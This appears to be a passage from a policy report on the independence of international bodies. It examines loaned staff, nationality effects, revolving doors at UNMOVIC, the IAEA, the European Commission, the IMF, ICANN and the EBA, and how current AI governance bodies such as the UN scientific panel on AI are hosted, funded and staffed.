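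The change also had drawbacks. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete with outsiders for UN jobs. The rule against sharing intelligence may have discouraged some governments from providing it, since they usually expect something in return or at least want to know whether their information was right. Experienced people were scarce, and once inspections began, the field teams and the analysts in New York competed for them. Governments still lent UNMOVIC surveillance aircraft and a few medical and communications staff.

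After UNMOVIC left Iraq, its budget was about $12 million a year, according to the Arms Control Association. That paid for 60 staff in New York and a roster of 383 experts, some of them on the staff. Full inspections cost more, but even a small organization could afford to keep trained people ready.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003, while American forces gathered nearby. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that had never been inspected before. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that many questions were still open but that his teams had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. This finding was unwelcome to the US government, which invaded with its allies anyway. Their own searches later found only old munitions, most of them badly degraded.

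UNMOVIC thus gave an accurate account under extreme pressure from the UN's most powerful member. UN contracts probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because Blix was stubborn, the Council was divided, and inspections lasted less than four months. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, objected that the new structure reduced the inspectorate's independence by giving the Security Council a much larger role in managing it. That is true, but a state can more easily abuse direct contact with its own employees than control it shares with 14 other Council members.

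### The nuclear agency's cost-free experts

The IAEA still borrows experts for its safeguards work, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. From the mid-1980s until 2003, its members allowed almost no real growth in its regular budget, even as the amount of material it had to check grew. It also needs skills that few people have outside national laboratories. The United States started a programme in 1977 to support safeguards with money, equipment and people, and other members later started their own.

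These cost-free experts mostly develop instruments and software, train staff or help with analysis. The inspectors are normally regular employees. The agency's board approves them, and a state can refuse a particular inspector. This division makes sense because a loaned engineer who improves a camera does not help decide whether a state has broken its obligations.

It offers less protection for secrets. If the reports about UNSCOM are right, the antennas entered Iraq with the technicians who fitted the cameras. Someone who builds the software for inspection data could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than an inspector who visits two plants a month. The agency therefore needs regular staff who understand the borrowed experts' work well enough to check it. An inspectorate for AI would have the same need if it borrowed engineers from AI companies.

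### How loyal are national experts in the European Commission?

Most loaned officials may be quite loyal to the body they are loaned to. The European Commission, the EU's executive, borrows national experts for up to six years, while their home employers keep paying their salaries. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) describes a survey sent early in 2011 to all 1,098 experts then working there, about 400 of whom replied. The experts rated separately how far they represented the Commission and their own government in their daily work, and how much weight they gave to the interests of each when they put forward a proposal. On both measures, the Commission tended to receive the higher rating.

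Expecting to return home made only a small difference. The Commission's treatment of the experts mattered more, as those who felt they were treated the same as permanent staff identified more closely with the Commission. *Contracted government* (Murdoch and Trondal, 2012) concluded that contracted staff mainly serve the institution they work in.

Soviet officials at the UN also expected to go home, and the prospect seems to have affected them much more, probably because of what awaited them there. A Danish or Spanish ministry can slow down an expert's promotion, but the expert can resign and find other work, and the ministry has no power over their family. EU governments also share many of the Commission's aims, so its experts seldom have to choose between the two, whereas staff loaned to an arms inspectorate by rival powers might often have to.

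Loyalties also vary inside the Commission. Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, in *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, found that experts from countries that wanted to keep more power at the national level were more likely to see themselves as their government's representatives. Earlier research by Trondal found that temporary officials tended to play several roles at once, which is easy to miss when they are asked to choose between loyalties.

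A survey cannot settle whom loaned staff serve. Nearly two thirds of the experts did not reply, and those who saw themselves as their government's agents had the most reason not to. An expert might also sincerely favour a national position after years in a ministry that held it, and feel no conflict. Comparing the proposals that national experts drafted with those of permanent staff on the same subjects would be more convincing, particularly where the expert's own country had much to gain.

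Even an accurate average would be a poor guide to the risk of leaks. A single person can leak the date of a surprise inspection, whereas one biased member of a group drafting a law can do only limited harm if the others are impartial. If 95 percent of loaned inspectors would never pass information to their governments, a team with 20 of them, each from a different country, would still have a 64 percent chance of including at least one who would. UN contracts cannot eliminate this risk, because a government can also recruit a spy among permanent staff, but they do stop governments from choosing who joins the team.

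## Do leaders and permanent staff favour their own countries or themselves?

An organization that hires its own staff can turn down the people governments offer on loan, but its executive head, who also comes from one of the member states, has a large say in which applicants it hires. A 2007 press report alleged that Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, had favoured fellow South Koreans for important posts.

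### Jobs for the head's compatriots

One allegation proves little, but researchers who studied 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 found a general pattern. A country gains professional staff at an agency when one of its citizens is the head or a deputy head. (Professional staff are experts whom agencies recruit worldwide. General service staff do support work, and agencies usually hire them locally.)

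Some countries are better at getting their citizens into all kinds of UN jobs, so the researchers compared each country with itself rather than with other countries. For the same agency, they compared years when one of the country's citizens led it with years when none did. They also allowed for trends that affected every country and for each country's existing staff numbers, working-age population, economic output, schooling, ties abroad, corruption and democracy.

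A leader in office added about 4 percent to their home country's professional staff at the agency in the following year, or about 4 people for a country with 100. For that country, five years of leadership would bring an estimated 20 extra staff if the yearly gain stayed the same, but some of the study's estimates show the gain shrinking after the leader takes office.

Countries did not gain staff unusually fast before one of their citizens became leader, and leaders had no clear effect on general service staff. Both results support the idea that leaders cause the increase in staff from their own countries. They do not entirely rule out the possibility that a government began pushing for the top job and for lower posts at the same time.

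The researchers propose two ways in which a leader brings in compatriots. The first is through funding from the leader's home country. Governments often promise aid to other members in return for votes for their candidate (a "dowry"), and some of that aid goes through the agency's own programmes. Agencies received more voluntary contributions from their leaders' home countries, and larger contributions were associated with more staff from those countries. This makes sense, because donors can often supply people for the programmes they fund.

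The second explanation is that the agency works more closely with the leader's country. When José Graziano da Silva of Brazil ran the Food and Agriculture Organization, he promoted his country's "Zero Hunger" strategy and brought in Brazilian experts. To look for this elsewhere, the researchers counted news reports of cooperation between agencies and countries, such as a German grant of €1.3 million for a UN cybersecurity project in Bosnia. Countries with leaders had more of these reports and also gained more staff. But news coverage is a rough measure, and a government might become more generous because its citizens already work at an agency. The effect of leadership was larger in agencies that rely heavily on voluntary contributions, as the first explanation predicts, though the difference was not statistically significant.

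Leaders from rich countries clearly brought in compatriots up to 2010. The effect weakened after that, while leaders from developing countries became more successful at bringing in their own compatriots. Countries that vote like the leader's own in the UN General Assembly also gain staff, even when they don't share its language. This may be because governments trade favours, or because leaders know more people in friendly countries.

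This is capture only if the extra staff change what the agency decides, which the researchers leave as an open question. They did tentatively check whether agencies perform worse when a few nationalities dominate the staff. They measured dominance by adding up the squares of each country's share of the staff. If ten countries each supply 10 percent, the result is 0.10. If one supplies 40 percent and six others 10 percent each, it is 0.22. Agencies with higher figures got lower ratings from the donor governments that assess them. But the researchers call this result only suggestive, because only 14 agencies had ratings and one unusual case, such as the agency for Palestinian refugees, could affect it a good deal.

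### Who gets the senior posts

Western countries hold far more senior UN posts than their number would suggest. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*, the Western group has 15 percent of UN members but received 48 percent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022. The five permanent members of the Security Council, less than 3 percent of the membership, received over 20 percent. That is close to their share of the world's population, about a quarter, though most of those people live in China. The Western group has only about an eighth of the world's people, so population does not explain its share.

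*Divided loyalties?* (Heinzel, 2021) notes that the economists Novosad and Werker call the number of a country's nationals in an organization "a measure of power". In the UN Secretariat, a country's investment in diplomacy predicts its hold on senior posts more reliably than its wealth, military spending or foreign aid. A middling power can therefore gain senior posts at fairly low cost. The finding also means that the posts partly result from influence the country already has, so it is hard to tell how much influence they add.

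### Posts instead of conditions

Donors may treat staff posts for their citizens as a substitute for attaching conditions to their money. Thorvaldsdottir (2025), in *Earmarking, staffing and control of international organizations*, found that rich donors with more citizens working at UN agencies earmarked their contributions to those agencies less strictly.

A government that gives an agency $20 million for vaccines can earmark the money for that purpose and demand regular reports. But if one of its citizens runs the vaccine department, it may give the money without conditions, because it expects the director to share its priorities or at least keep it informed. Having a citizen in that post partly replaces the earmark. If donors generally reason like this, a fall in earmarking doesn't prove that an agency has become more independent. Donors who agree to drop their conditions may also ask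 for more posts for their citizens.

The pattern also held for staff who have nothing to do with policy, which complicates this explanation. A payroll officer cannot steer money toward a donor's favourite programme, so donors may just trust an agency that employs many of their citizens. Trust would produce the same statistics without giving donors any more control.

The finding can be consistent with the study of the 25 agencies, in which money and staff rose together, because that study measured how much governments gave and Thorvaldsdottir measured how tightly they restricted it. A government with its nationals on the staff could well give more and restrict it less. Lundgren and Strindevall (2023) reviewed 76 publications on influence in multilateral aid organizations and concluded that it comes from continuous work through several channels at once. A donor may relax its earmarks a little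 when it gains a post, but the most influential donors probably have many earmarks and many posts.

### Does nationality predict what officials do?

The clearest evidence of officials favouring their own countries comes from the European Commission, whose members must act independently of the governments that nominate them. Gehring and Schneider studied the agriculture commissioner, the only commissioner with sole responsibility for a particular fund. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their work, a country's share of the whole EU budget rose by one percentage point while one of its citizens held the post, an increase worth about €850 million a year on average.

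Commissioners are politicians, however, and few international officials have as much money to direct to their home countries. Heinzel studied more ordinary staff, using over 50,000 contracts from about 1,700 World Bank projects. The borrowing government awards these contracts, and a Bank employee supervises. Local firms were more likely to win when the supervisor was working in his or her own country.

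That looks like favouritism, but the Bank wants local firms to win more contracts, because the profits and jobs then stay in the country it is trying to help. Heinzel therefore checked for restricted bidding, a common sign of corruption, and found that it was less frequent when supervisors worked in their own countries. He concludes that they were using their local knowledge to do the Bank's work better. This is persuasive for the cruder kinds of favouritism, but the check would not detect a supervisor tipping off a friend's firm about an open competition. However, a survey that Heinzel cites found that UN staff consider foreign colleagues more impartial than those working in their own countries.

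An official's beliefs may matter at least as much as nationality. *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis, 2024) uses data on the careers of 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials who lead negotiations with a borrowing country, and on over 15,000 loan conditions from 1980 to 2016. Most chiefs stay with a country for two or three years before moving to another, so the researchers could use each chief's record in other countries to predict the conditions in the current one, much as legal scholars use a judge's past sentences to measure leniency.

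Chiefs who had been unusually demanding elsewhere set 6 or 7 percent more conditions, or about two more per programme. The effect on tax policy was larger. A chief whose record of demanding tax increases was one standard deviation above average asked for 12.7 percent more of them. In Haiti, a loan programme that began in 2006 had no conditions on opening up markets. A new chief with a more right-wing record arrived in 2007 and added five privatization conditions, covering a port, an industrial park, the telephone company and a state bank. That chief left the next year, and a left-leaning successor kept one such condition at first and then none.

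Education seems to be part of the explanation. Chiefs from American universities known for favouring government intervention, such as Harvard, demanded fewer spending limits and fewer market reforms. Those from more free-market departments, such as Chicago, did not differ clearly from the average chief. Students may choose universities that suit their politics, so this does not show that the teaching changed their minds.

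*Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) found that the IMF demands less labour market deregulation when its managing director is on the political left. *Playing Favorites* (2014) found that the IMF also favours borrowing countries whose economic policymakers share its officials' beliefs.

An organization that only balances nationalities could therefore still hire people who all think alike. But nationality might better predict how staff behave if governments chose candidates for their loyalty. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, argue that populist leaders prefer to place political appointees rather than experts in international organizations, partly to gain control over those organizations. A loyal appointee would side with the home government more readily than the career staff whom Heinzel studied.

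### Staff who want a bigger organization

Staff can also tilt an organization toward their own interests. The economist Roland Vaubel argued that international bureaucracies try to maximize their funding and their mandates. A larger budget brings more posts and promotions, and a wider mandate gives staff reasons to ask for a larger budget. Staff also know more about the work than members do, so members find it hard to tell whether a request for money is justified. Malis and colleagues make a similar assumption about the secretariat in their model.

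The growth of the IMF fits this argument. Its founders wanted a code of conduct to prevent a return to the destructive currency and trade policies of the 1930s. By the end of the century it was attaching conditions on privatization and labour markets to its loans, which critics called "mission creep". Yet members approve the loans, and borrowers' problems had changed considerably since 1944. Blaming the staff would require evidence that members would have refused the new tasks if they had known as much as the staff did.

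Staff who want more money also often fail to get it, as the long freezes on WHO's dues and the IAEA's regular budget showed. Vaubel's argument applies better to voluntary contributions, because staff can seek a willing donor without persuading the whole membership. Staff who badly want to expand their organization may therefore make it more dependent on donors.

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore offer another explanation, in which international bureaucracies can go wrong without anyone being selfish. Members respect these organizations for their expertise and impartial rules, but the same rules can lead staff to follow a procedure after it has stopped serving its purpose, or to apply one remedy to countries with very different problems. Staff who have spent years inside an organization may not notice. Such a failure is not capture if nobody gains from it, and cutting the budget would not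 fix it, because that would penalize self-interest without changing how staff think.

If members supervise the staff closely, as Vaubel's argument might suggest they should, governments may use that supervision for their own ends. *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2023) summarizes Ranjit Lall's finding that international organizations with more autonomy in practice perform better. He judged performance by whether they met their stated goals, at reasonable cost and with attention to the people they deal with. In his account, autonomy comes less from the founding treaty than from the staff's expertise and their alliances with outside groups. Good performance might also partly explain autonomy, since members have less reason to interfere with an organization that is doing well.

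Reinsberg and Siauwijaya's own results are consistent with this. They used 64 assessments of 32 organizations from 2009 to 2021 and found that organizations with more earmarked money had weaker planning, management and monitoring, even after allowing for differences in autonomy. An increase of one standard deviation in earmarking was associated with a fall of more than a third of a standard deviation in these scores. However, they found no effect on the results the organizations achieved.

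Lall's finding and Vaubel's argument can both be right if staff are free in some matters and not in others. For example, members can decide how many inspectors to employ without having any say in what the inspectors report. But autonomy helps only if staff want to carry out the mandate, as Reinsberg and Siauwijaya point out. At the IMF, mission chiefs' beliefs had no statistically significant effect on loans to close allies of the United States, where great-power interests were presumably stronger. Their beliefs mattered most for other borrowers, so keeping governments out of lending decisions would give mission chiefs more room to follow their own politics. Moving them every two or three years at least limits how long one chief's beliefs can affect a country.

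## What happens when officials move between the body, governments and industry?

IMF mission chiefs usually move from one country to another while staying at the IMF. Staff of other technical bodies may leave for a company the body regulates or a government that oversees it, and some came from such a company or government. This movement, known as the revolving door, can bias a body's decisions in three ways. Officials may do favours for a company they hope will hire them. Those who came from industry may continue to see problems as the industry does. Former officials may still get a hearing from old colleagues when nobody else would.

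| How the revolving door works | When it affects decisions | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours for a future employer | Before the official leaves | The official is easier on that company than on others, and easier than colleagues are |
| Habits from a past employer | After the official arrives | Recruits from industry decide like cases differently from colleagues, even when their old employer has nothing at stake |
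| Access after leaving | After the official leaves | A company does better once it hires the official, and worse again when the official's contacts leave |

### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The best measurements come from national agencies. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied US patent examiners, many of whom leave after a few years for the law firms that file patent applications. They linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners could not choose the easy ones from a favourite firm.

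Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann report the increase as 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, which implies that the grant rate rose from about 67 percent to between 76 and 79 percent. The extra patents were also worse, with 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents.

This could have an innocent explanation, such as examiners joining firms whose work they already admired. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but might have. An examiner who wants to work in a particular place can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so has a reason to be lenient with all of them. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms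 were hiring. Examiners who later left the agency also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, but examiners who stayed did not.

That is strong evidence that examiners favoured future employers, though they may have done so without any agreement. The pay gap was fairly small. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a newly qualified patent attorney earns up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann expect the problem to be worse where industry pays far more than the regulator.

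Research on other agencies has produced different results. Studies of American bank examiners have tended not to find capture, and law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, hire its harsher prosecutors. A tough official will impress an employer that wants skill. A patent examiner, however, can be lenient to a firm and still look competent to it, because the firm can see how tough the examiner is on other firms' applications.

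There is less evidence for the other two mechanisms. *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, an American study from 2012, found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their income when that senator left office, which suggests that clients were paying for the connection. Chicago Booth's *Should we stop revolving door* reports that former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years that they meant to represent clients before the agency, some within days of leaving. The notices establish that access was common but not that it worked. The closest evidence on habits of thought is the finding that IMF mission chiefs carried their policy leanings from one country to the next, but it concerned their beliefs in general rather than the effect of time in industry.

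### The ICANN chairman who joined a domain company

On 20 June 2011 ICANN's board voted in Singapore on whether to let companies apply for large numbers of new domain endings, such as .radio or .nyc. The chairman, Peter Dengate Thrush, a New Zealand barrister, was a leading supporter of the plan, and his term was about to end. *New gTLD program approved* (Murphy, 2011) reports that the plan passed by 13 votes to 1, with two abstentions. One director abstained because he worked for a registrar. The other, Mike Silber, thought the programme was not ready and complained of "ego-driven deadlines". Dengate Thrush told Intellectual Property Watch's *ICANN board approves long awaited plan for new internet domains* (2011) that further delay would have made things only marginally better.

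Four weeks later he became executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a London-listed company that planned to apply for dozens of the new endings. Its announcement, *Peter Dengate Thrush appointed as Chairman* (2011), credited him with leading the board to approve the programme. The company also gave him options on 15 million shares at 8 pence each, about the market price, so he stood to make £1.2 million if the share price doubled.

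The former ICANN chair broke no rule by joining M+M. Murphy (2011), in *Former ICANN chair joins M+M*, recalls that a reporter at the press conference in Singapore had asked the chair and two senior executives whether anything would stop them from joining a new domain company, and the answer was basically no.

The evidence that the chairman's vote was a favour to a future employer is weak, even though it looks like one. The plan would have passed without his vote, so at most he sped it up. The plan also helped every would-be applicant, not just the one that hired him, and a chairman who sincerely believed in new domains would have done the same. This case involves only one official and one decision, so it doesn't allow the comparisons that Tabakovic and Wollmann made across a million decisions.

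Even so, the reaction was strong. In September Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the Commerce Department, which then held ICANN's contract, about the revolving door (Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Calls for Ethics Rules to Prevent Revolving Door* (2011)). In December the board adopted ICANN's *Board Member Rules on Conflicts of Interest for New gTLDs* (2011). For 12 months after approving an application for a new domain, directors could not work for any company involved with that domain.

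The rule would not have stopped Dengate Thrush, because he had voted for the programme as a whole, before anybody could apply. The rule also did not cover staff. Michael Salazar, who ran the application programme for ICANN until June 2012, became finance chief of the same company that December (Top Level Domain Holdings' *Board Appointment* (2012)).

In March 2012 the Commerce Department warned ICANN to tighten its conflict-of-interest rules or risk losing a central role (Pfanner's *Ethics Fight Over Domain Names Intensifies* (2012)). ICANN's chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, publicly asked how it could serve the public good if all its top leaders came from the domain industry. That October, Dengate Thrush announced that he would step down as a director of the company, which by then had 92 applications for itself, its clients and its partners (TheDomains' *Peter Dengate Thrush stepping down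 as director of Minds Machines TLDH* (2012)).

### The attempted sale of .org

Charities and other non-commercial groups have traditionally used .org. In 2002 ICANN chose the Internet Society, a non-profit, to run it, and the Society set up another non-profit, the Public Interest Registry, to do the work. In 2018 the registry took in nearly $95 million and passed more than $48 million of it to the Society.

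On 30 June 2019 ICANN renewed the .org registry's contract and removed the cap on prices. More than 3,000 public comments had opposed removing the cap and six had supported it, according to *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020). That November the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. With about 10.5 million .org names in use, each dollar added to the yearly price could bring the new owner $10.5 million a year.

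Ethos's website did not name Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016. But registration records showed that he had registered the name ethoscapital.org on 7 May 2019, nearly eight weeks before ICANN lifted the cap (Domain Incite's *I attempt to answer ICA’s questions about the “terrible blunder” .org acquisition*). The registry then confirmed that his consulting company was advising Ethos (DomainGang's *Dot .ORGy*). One of the two employees on the website had worked with him at ICANN. Allen Grogan, ICANN's former head of contract compliance, was also an adviser, but this emerged only after ICANN asked about former employees.

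Critics suspected that ICANN had raised the value of the registry to benefit its former officials. ICANN's chair told The Register that ICANN had not known of the deal when it approved the contract (*Internet world despairs as non-profit .org sold for $$$$ to private equity*, 2019), and the registry's head said that neither organization had known. No public evidence contradicts them. Michele Neylon, who runs an Irish registrar, pointed out that Chehadé had left ICANN more than three years earlier. Even a two-year cooling-off period, during which former officials may not take certain jobs, would have expired by then.

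The sale needed ICANN's consent. To win support, Ethos and the registry offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. ICANN's board objected that the registry's directors would have to approve the council's members, so the owners might capture the council.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, demanded information from ICANN in January 2020. On 15 April he urged ICANN to refuse, citing its charter as a California non-profit and promising to take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. ICANN's board had planned to decide that week but took the item off its agenda, according to Domain Name Wire.

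ICANN refused consent on 30 April. In its *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the directors objected to turning a non-profit into a company with $360 million of debt that would benefit the sellers and investors. They also complained that they had not learned exactly who those investors were. They said Becerra's letter was one factor but did not decide the matter alone. Neither Becerra nor the directors cited the role of former ICANN officials as a reason. Murphy (2020) reported that Ethos said the refusal set a "dangerous precedent".

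If Chehadé's connections gave Ethos any special access, it was not enough to complete the purchase. Much of the credit for stopping it belongs to the public outcry and to an official with legal power over ICANN. Being subject to one state's law usually endangers an international body, but here the host state's official was protecting the body's users from a private buyer.

Within months, Ethos's website listed Chehadé as co-chief executive, and three of its eight listed staff had come from ICANN, as Domain Name Wire noticed. Ethos later took over Donuts, a large registry company run by Akram Atallah, who had been Chehadé's deputy at ICANN (Domain Incite's *10 Years Ago… new gTLDs, ICANN pay, DNS abuse and ethics* (2021)).

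### A bank regulator's director becomes a lobbyist

ICANN had few rules to apply, but the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, could forbid a former official from taking a new job for up to two years under EU staff rules. In 2019 its executive director, Adam Farkas, accepted an offer to run the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which lobbies for large banks. The authority approved the move, with limits on his lobbying and on the subjects he could handle, and he started in February 2020.

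That May, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, concluded that the authority should have forbidden Farkas's move. She argued that if this move did not justify a ban, no move would. She also found that the authority had not cut off his access to confidential information as soon as it knew where he was going. The authority promised to be stricter. She did not examine whether Farkas had favoured banks while in office, and his value to the lobby could have come entirely from his knowledge and contacts.

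### AI companies and public institutes

Most experts on the most advanced AI models work for the few companies that build them. Governments that want to test these models recruit from the same companies, and later lose staff to them.

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which in August 2024 signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Her move resembles the ICANN chairman's, but she had much less to offer a future employer because the institute could not license a model or block its release. The director of an inspectorate that could stop a training run would have more to offer. American law does not usually stop senior officials from taking such jobs, but it bars them for a year from lobbying the agency they left, and permanently from representing others on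 specific matters they handled.

Others have moved from industry into government. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the first Trump administration, became an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. In March 2025 he returned to government as head of the White House science office. In Britain, Jade Leung went from OpenAI to the government's AI Security Institute, where she became chief technology officer, and in 2025 the prime minister made her his AI adviser. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep such officials away from decisions about a company whose shares they hold, but they can't remove assumptions the officials may have brought with them, which would be hard to separate from their knowledge.

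Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government until July 2026, two years after he left office. The committee could only advise. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work to other bodies.

In early 2026, two technology companies appointed former officials who had left the White House years before, so no cooling-off period still applied. Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president in January. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the same White House, joined Anthropic's board in February. Such connections do not always protect a company. Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* recounts that soon after Liddell's appointment, the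 Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on the use of its AI.

### Open doors or cooling-off periods?

The case for letting people move freely is strong in a field with so few experts. A body that refused anyone with industry experience would have to rely on what companies told it, and one that made leaving difficult would find it harder to recruit. In an August 2011 email discussion among people involved in ICANN (archived in ICANN 2011), one participant argued that many of those who run the organisation will come from its community and return to it, unless outsiders are to fill the board. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban on such moves could put talented people off becoming examiners, and add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

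The cost of a ban on working in industry after leaving a public post grows with the gap between industry and public pay. An AI researcher earning $1 million a year who spent two years at an inspectorate paying $200,000 a year would give up $1.6 million. If a ban then kept her out of work for a year, her total loss would rise to $2.6 million, or $2.4 million if the inspectorate continued her salary for that year. Few people would accept those terms unless they cared a great deal about the work.

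Recusal, in which officials stay out of decisions that affect their own interests, is much less burdensome, but it works badly when conflicts are common. In February 2012, seven of ICANN's 21 directors stepped out of a discussion of new domains. Four of the seven were voting directors, which left 12 of the 16 voting directors in a meeting that required at least nine. Recusal also depends on officials declaring their conflicts, and an examiner who only hopes for a job at a firm has nothing to declare.

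Cooling-off rules have mostly left gaps. ICANN's rule did not cover the kind of vote that had prompted it, and the European Banking Authority chose not to use its strongest power in an obvious case. These cases are little evidence of how a well-drafted and enforced ban would work. Such a ban should reduce favours, because a reward that comes a year late is worth less and the company may no longer want to give it. It should also weaken access, as old colleagues move on and inside knowledge goes out of date, which in AI can happen within months. It would do nothing about habits of thought, because new recruits bring those with them.

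## How are today's AI bodies and proposals hosted, paid for and staffed?

No international AI body can currently inspect a company or stop a training run. Governments that want a stronger body will probably build on an existing one, so it matters who hosts, funds and staffs today's bodies. Interest is growing fast, and 128 delegations spoke about AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

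There are four main bodies. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly assessment of the technology. Britain launched a similar assessment, the International AI Safety Report, in 2023. A network links the national institutes that test advanced models. China and 28 other states founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental organization, in July 2026.

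| Body | Where the staff work | Who pays | Who chooses the leading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN offices | The UN's existing budget, plus donors | The Secretary-General proposes, the Assembly appoints |
| International AI Safety Report | Britain's AI Security Institute | Britain | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers |
| Network of institutes | National institutes | Each government pays for its own | Each government |
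| WAICO | Shanghai | Members' dues, donors and project income | A council of all members |

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. These limits make it hard for one country or company to pack the panel, but no rule limits how many members come from the AI industry as a whole.

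The Secretary-General has a great deal of control over the list of candidates for the Scientific Panel on AI. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes an earlier draft that would have let a committee of 20 choose the panel. Member states would have nominated and elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. In the final version, he submits exactly as many names as there are seats, so the Assembly can approve or reject his list but has no other candidates to choose from.

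There is a good case for limiting governments' role in choosing the panel, since they might have traded seats on an elected committee. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments. But the Secretary-General, who proposes the members, depends on governments too, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto his appointment. António Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. The panel's current terms end in February 2029, so that successor will presumably propose the next 40 members.

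The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the first panel in February 2026. The Philippine Inquirer reports that the US delegate said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained that the selection had not been transparent. The complaint about transparency is the stronger one, because the Assembly saw only the finished list. The objection to ceding authority is hard to reconcile with the panel's membership and powers. Two of the 40 members are American, according to the research institute IISD. No country can have more than two, and the panel has no authority over AI.

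The panel has no budget of its own. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic fund. It complains that the panel has not published the amounts, any conditions on them, or how much of the support is money. The resolution called for contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names hardly meets that standard, because outsiders cannot tell whether one donor provides a tenth of the support or nearly all of it.

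Tech Policy Press says this is not evidence of capture, and the panel's membership gives little reason to suspect it. Four of the 40 members are nationals of the three donor countries, two of them German. Spain also offered to host the first in-person meeting, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The greater danger is that the panel could not easily do without any one of its donors. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, also relies on voluntary contributions. In July 2025 its secretariat had to write to members asking for more, and the IPCC records that it also cut staff travel and froze a vacant post.

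The secretariat may have more influence over the panel than the donors do. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies runs it, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The same three bodies reviewed more than 2,600 applications for the panel. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. This is a valuable protection, but the members had only about 18 weeks between their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and 6 July, when their report was due in Geneva. Experts with other jobs and so little time are likely to rely on whoever can gather material and prepare drafts. The panel can limit this influence, because the secretariat gives "substantive support" only when the panel asks for it.

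Members must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and keep the disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them, and Tech Policy Press found no individual declarations. The resolution also sets no penalty for hiding a conflict and no procedure for removing a member. One advantage of having no removal procedure is that a government cannot easily force out an inconvenient scientist the way the United States forced out José Bustani at the chemical weapons inspectorate.

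Governments can instead threaten the panel as a whole. The Assembly may decide whether to continue it during the session that opens in September 2027, well over a year before the members' terms end. The consensus of 2025 has already broken down. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia proposed the draft, which supported the work of the panel and of the Global Dialogue, the yearly UN meeting where the panel presents its report, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Two of the panel's donors, Germany and Spain, belong to the EU, so some of the governments paying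 for the panel may dislike Russia's support for it.

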